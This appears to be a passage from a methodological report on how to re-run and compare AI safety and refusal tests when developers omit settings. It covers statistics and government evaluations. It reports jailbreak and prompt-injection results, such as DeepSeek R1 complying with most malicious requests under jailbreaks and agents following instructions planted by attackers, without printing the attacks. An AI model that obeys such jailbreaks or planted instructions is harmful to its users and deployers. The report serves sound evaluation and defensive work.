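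STREAM includes most of what a reader would need. If a developer applied it to refusal tests, only the chat template and the reasoning level would lack their own item. It covers only chemical and biological tests, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to other dangerous capabilities. A version for refusal tests would also need an item on false refusals, which there is no reason to measure in a test of biological knowledge.

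*What You Prompt Is What You Get* (Caut, Zenebe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "prompt card" with one section for context, including system prompts, and another for the structure of the prompt. The original model card has neither section. But the prompt card drops the model card's sections on metrics and evaluation data, so a reader could match a prompt to a score only if the developer published both cards and linked them.

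### Reasons for leaving settings out

The omissions that developers explain are usually of a test or a name. Google said that thorough tests of a more capable model often give enough assurance about Gemma 3. OpenAI called its older refusal test uninformative because recent models do so well on it. Meta withheld competitors' names for Llama 3 because outsiders can't reproduce results from internal test sets.

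OpenAI's argument is sound, and the company was right to respond by adding a harder test and publishing the results of both tests. None of these arguments is a reason to publish a score without its system prompt or temperature, and the developers don't appear to have given one elsewhere in the documents discussed here.

Reed and colleagues, writing as outsiders, think developers may withhold details of how they ran a model because the details could help attackers or have commercial value. The worry about attackers is reasonable for severe-risk tests, where a good description of the prompts might also serve as instructions. It is much weaker for refusal tests of open-weight models, because an attacker who has the weights can already try any prompt, template or temperature, and gains little from learning which ones the developer used. If fear of attackers were the main reason, developers would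 also disclose the least about their most dangerous tests, but OpenAI disclosed the most about those tests for gpt-oss.

For details that really are sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. OpenAI similarly showed outside reviewers unpublished details of its fine-tuning work, but didn't ask them to review the refusal tests.

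Liability is another possible reason. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help to sell a model, while published risks could make lawsuits from harmed customers more likely. This would better explain why a company publishes no safety score than why it publishes one without the settings, since publishing the score probably creates most of the legal exposure.

Critics of mandatory disclosure argue that it burdens companies and buries useful information under less useful information. Chae and colleagues respond that this criticism mostly concerns notices for consumers, whereas people who read model cards tend to have technical skills, but they accept that a template shouldn't ask for everything. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies often write these reports on tight commercial schedules, and one company said its team was too busy to take part in the Transparency Index.

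The extra work partly justifies not testing more configurations. To report refusals at all three reasoning levels, OpenAI would have had to run and grade its tests three times. But naming the configuration already used takes very little work, because the values are in whatever code ran the test. AI2 gave the temperature, top-p and number of runs for its safety tests in a short passage of an appendix.

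## How to re-run a safety test when settings are missing

A re-tester who can't find a setting has to pick a value, and the new score will depend partly on that choice. Checking a published score requires the files and settings the developer most likely used at the time. A deployer wants to know how often the model will give unsafe answers in a particular product, with today's files and the product's system prompt. One series of runs can serve both purposes if it starts from the developer's configuration, as far as it is known, and changes the settings in steps to match the deployer's.

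### The procedure

1. Pin the weights and the files that come with them by recording the exact version of each.
2. Turn a test conversation into a string with the model's own chat template, and read the string.
3. Take the sampling values from the developer's documents or, if they give none, from the generation configuration file.
4. Send every setting explicitly, and record any value that the serving software still supplies.
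5. Check the set-up by reproducing a capability score that the developer has published.
6. Run the safety test in the documented configuration, or in the default one if the developer documented none.
7. Change one setting at a time until the configuration matches the intended deployment.

A model's name isn't enough to identify its files. Meta replaced Muse Glimmer's chat template after release and removed the default system prompt from Llama 2's code, without renaming either model. Hugging Face gives each saved version of a repository its own identifier, which a re-tester can specify when downloading. The best version for checking a published score is the one that was current when the developer ran the test.

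Reading the string the template produces takes a minute and can prevent a wasted run. If the test conversation is a single user message, the string should contain that message and the template's markers. Any other text, such as the date in Llama 3.1 or the reasoning instruction in Muse Glimmer, came from the template. The re-tester should set the date by hand so that every run sends the same text. A harness or client can still add text after the template is applied, so the string is also worth comparing with the server's log of a real request.

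Serving software doesn't always read the generation configuration file, which is why the re-tester should send the sampling values with every request.

For the last step, suppose a retailer wants to run a model quantized to 4 bits as a shopping assistant, with its own system prompt and a filter on the answers.

| Run | System prompt | Precision | Filter | What the change from the previous run measures |
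|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 16-bit | Off | – |
| 2 | None | 16-bit | Off | How much the score moves when no setting changes |
| 3 | The retailer's | 16-bit | Off | The system prompt |
| 4 | The retailer's | 4-bit | Off | Quantization, with the prompt in place |
| 5 | The retailer's | 4-bit | On | The filter, with the prompt and quantization in place |

The retailer would compare run 1 with the developer's score and use run 5 to predict its own score. Run 5 needs no new answers because the retailer can pass the saved answers from run 4 through the filter.

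The order of the changes affects the results. If the system prompt already prevents most harmful answers, the filter has little left to catch and will look less useful than it would alone. Changing the system prompt early makes sense because it is one of the settings most likely to change the score. Every run should also include harmless prompts, such as XSTest's safe questions, to measure false refusals.

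### Settings that enter unnoticed

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, the September 2026 study that ran Qwen 2.5 7B through the hosting company Together, is unusually clear about which settings were left at their defaults. It reports a temperature of 0.2 and a cap of 768 tokens. The researchers didn't set top-p, top-k, a random seed or a repetition penalty, so Together's defaults applied. They also didn't record the host's exact model version or quantization settings.

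The client software also added "/no_think" to Qwen's system messages, so even the condition without a safety prompt had a system message. The directive itself probably had little effect on refusals. But some templates insert a default system prompt only when a conversation has no system message. With such a template, the model would have run without the default prompt that ordinary users get, because the directive counted as a system message.

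The study's comparison between its two conditions is still sound, since both contained the directive. An outsider would have more trouble reproducing the 5.9% rate measured without a safety prompt, because sending no system message would give the model a different string from the one used in the study. Rendering the template wouldn't reveal the difference, so the re-tester would have to check what the client sent.

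How to count failed requests is another hidden choice. In the study's five-answer run of Gemma 3n E4B, 40 of the 28,470 requests ended in an error, and the researchers counted these as not unsafe. About 180 answers were unsafe. If all 40 missing answers had also been unsafe, the rate would have risen from 0.63% to 0.77%. That increase is only 0.14 percentage points, but it is more than a fifth of the original rate.

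Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, used default API settings to simulate typical use. The one exception was Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, which requires an API version and a cap on answer length. Contreras set the cap to 1,024 tokens. The paper also gives the test dates, the platform and each model's version name, which is more than many developers disclose.

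Default settings are reasonable for studying what customers of hosted models get, but they are a poor basis for re-testing downloaded weights, because each platform has its own defaults and can change them later. Contreras reached DeepSeek's R1 through Bedrock, so its average safety score of 64.9% describes R1 as Amazon served it in May and June 2025. Someone who ran the weights with DeepSeek's recommended temperature could get a different score and would not be able to tell why from the phrase "default settings".

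### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a developer reports a violation rate of 4% on 1,974 prompts, the size of Meta's Llama 2 test. That is about 79 violations. The standard error, which measures how much the rate would typically vary by chance, depends on the rate p and the number of prompts n:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,974) ≈ 0.44 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 0.9 points, so it runs from 3.1% to 4.9%.

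A re-run has its own chance error of about the same size. For two independent runs, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single run, so the gap must exceed:

1.96 × √2 × 0.44 ≈ 1.2 percentage points

A re-tester who gets 5.0% therefore has no good evidence that anything differs from the developer's test, but a result of 5.5% would be good evidence. In smaller tests, the gap must be much larger to count as good evidence. The table assumes a violation rate of 4%.

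| Prompts | Margin for one run | Gap needed between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 1,974 | 0.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 5,694 | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |

If a re-tester samples each of 1,974 prompts five times, the 9,870 answers aren't all independent, because a prompt that draws one unsafe answer is likely to draw another. The re-tester should first average the scores for each prompt, then calculate the confidence interval from those 1,974 averages.

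Chance error also limits what an outsider can learn by trying several configurations to see which one matches the published score. Two configurations with true rates of 4.0% and 4.5% would usually both look like a match. A match therefore shows only that the developer could have used that configuration.

### Comparing the same prompts in pairs

The 1.2-point threshold assumes the two runs used separate samples of prompts. If both used the same prompts, a re-tester can compare them more precisely by looking at which verdicts changed.

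Suppose run 1 has 79 violations and run 3, with the new system prompt, has 97. The rate rises from 4.0% to 4.9%, which is within the noise by the calculation above. Comparing the two runs prompt by prompt shows more clearly whether the new system prompt made a difference.

| | Violation in run 3 | Safe in run 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation in run 1 | 70 | 9 |
| Safe in run 1 | 27 | 1,868 |

Only 36 verdicts changed, 27 for the worse and 9 for the better. If the system prompt had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation. This calculation is called McNemar's test. With 36 changed verdicts, a gap of about 12 prompts, or 0.6 points, would have been enough to reach the same conclusion, which is half the gap the unpaired comparison requires.

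The paired test requires a verdict for each prompt, which developers rarely publish. A re-tester can usually use it to compare runs 1 to 5 with each other, but has to use the less sensitive method to compare run 1 with the developer's score.

Changing the grader between runs makes the comparison unreliable, even when the overall rates are similar. The precision and recall figures in the September 2026 study imply that its automatic grader marked 90 of 200 answers as failures (45%) and a human grader marked 96 (48%). But both graders marked only 73 of the same answers as failures, so switching graders would have changed 40 verdicts with no change in the model's answers.

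Using a different prompt set is just as damaging. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1 and that all 50 worked. In its own jailbreak test, DeepSeek found a violation rate of 85.9% without its filter. If that rate had applied to the Cisco prompts, the chance of all 50 succeeding would have been about 1 in 2,000. The two tests must have differed in their prompts, their grading or some other setting, and neither result shows that the other is wrong. DeepSeek reported a rate of only 4.3% with its filter, so the Cisco result suggests that the filter was either absent or ineffective in that test.

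### How government evaluators chose their settings

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests open-weight models from Chinese developers. A Just Security article counts five CAISI reports on these models since January 2025 and cites them in support of US action to "degrade China's AI developers". Because test results are used to argue for policy, it matters whether a score reflects the model or the settings chosen for the test.

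CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

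*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the developers' services. CAISI can only have done this with the open-weight models, because the public can't download GPT-5 or Opus 4. If the hosted US models had their filters on, CAISI compared unfiltered weights with complete systems. DeepSeek's own jailbreak results suggest that filtering alone could produce a gap nearly as wide as the one CAISI found. The 94% figure is still more relevant for a firm that plans to install R1-0528 without a filter.

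Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls CAISI's evaluation a "political hit piece". Hartford makes models with their refusals removed, so he has a stake in the argument, but some of his objections concern the method. He says CAISI used private benchmarks nobody can reproduce, left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, and did not clearly distinguish using DeepSeek's service from running its weights.

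The first objection is correct, although keeping prompts private also stops developers from training on them. The second is only partly correct, because CAISI did include gpt-oss. But NIST's summary gives a single jailbreak figure for the US reference models, so readers can't see how the open-weight model compared with the hosted ones. The third objection is mostly about sending data to China, which doesn't affect whether a model refuses a request.

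CAISI explained its configuration in more detail in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, the Beijing company behind this open-weight model, had published no safeguard scores to reproduce, so CAISI ran its own tests.

| Setting | What CAISI chose | Reason given, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Downloaded from Hugging Face and run on its own servers | Results from a hosted service could differ, especially for safety |
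| Precision | FP8, an 8-bit format | Z.ai seems to serve this version itself |
| Temperature, top-p, answer length and system prompt | Z.ai's recommendations | The report doesn't print the values |
| Reasoning level | Maximum | Z.ai's recommendation |
| Filters in the safety tests | None for open models, on for US hosted models | Each matches what users would get |
| Grader | Language models | The report doesn't name them |

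These choices are sensible for testing how the downloaded model behaves. But a reader who wants the temperature has to look up Z.ai's recommendation, which Z.ai could change.

CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's scores on two capability benchmarks to rule out configuration errors and check that the 8-bit format hadn't made the model noticeably worse. CAISI (2026) did a similar check on one benchmark when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities. These checks are useful because small details can change scores. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on maths benchmarks when CAISI left out a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answers.

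However, matching a model's published capability scores, such as maths, can't confirm the safety configuration, because a re-tester could match them all with the wrong system prompt for the safety test. Mistral 7B's safety prompt, for example, changed its refusals far more than its MT-Bench score.

GLM-5.2's safety results depended on how the request was framed. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, though with so few requests a single answer changes the compliance rate by 3.3 percentage points. It never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. Choosing the best jailbreak for each model gives a worst-case result, which isn't comparable to an average over random jailbreaks such as DeepSeek's.

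CAISI also safety-tested DeepSeek's V4, which provides some of the evidence that DeepSeek's April card lacks. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the US models.

CAISI doesn't always have the weights when it tests a model. In July 2026, it and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, days before the planned release of the weights, reports that Moonshot's hosting set-up limited which tests they could run. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed. In the tests, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. If those safeguards included a filter on the hosted version, the downloaded model is unlikely to be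 any more cautious.

The Kimi K3 assessment also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development. CAISI's report from earlier that month gives 21.4%, with an error of 0.9 points. If the newer score has a similar error, the gap is about twice what chance would typically produce. The earlier report describes CAISI's own version of the benchmark and a limit of 300 messages per task, but the later one gives no comparable details, so readers can't tell whether the gap is due to chance or a changed setting.

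CAISI handled a changed test better in its December 2025 evaluation of an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Because it had added questions to its test of Chinese government censorship, it warned readers not to compare the new scores directly with those in the DeepSeek report.

### A record to publish

A re-tester can avoid most of these problems by keeping a one-page record and a file of results. The record should show whether each value came from the developer, the re-tester or a software default. The re-tester should start it before the first run, because some details may not be saved otherwise. The September 2026 study gives the exact code version for one of its graders but not the exact version of the model, because the researchers hadn't saved that information during the runs.

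Some re-testers have good reasons to keep prompts private. Contreras, for example, withheld most of his so that developers couldn't train on them. Such re-testers can still number their prompts and publish the verdict for each, so that anyone who later gets access to the prompts can make a paired comparison.

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model files | Repository, version identifier, precision and quantization method |
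| Input | One complete string as the server received it, including any system prompt and date |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, top-k, seed, cap on answer length and answers per prompt |
| Reasoning | The level, and whether the grader saw the reasoning |
| Software | Names and versions of the harness, client and server |
| Filters | Which ones were on, and whether they checked requests, answers or both |
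| Prompts | Source, version and number, with a reason for any that the re-tester dropped |
| Grader | Exact version, instructions, definition of a violation and agreement with human graders |
| Missing answers | Number of errors, empty answers and cut-off answers, and how the re-tester counted them |
| Results | Violation and false-refusal rates with intervals, and the verdict on every prompt in every run |
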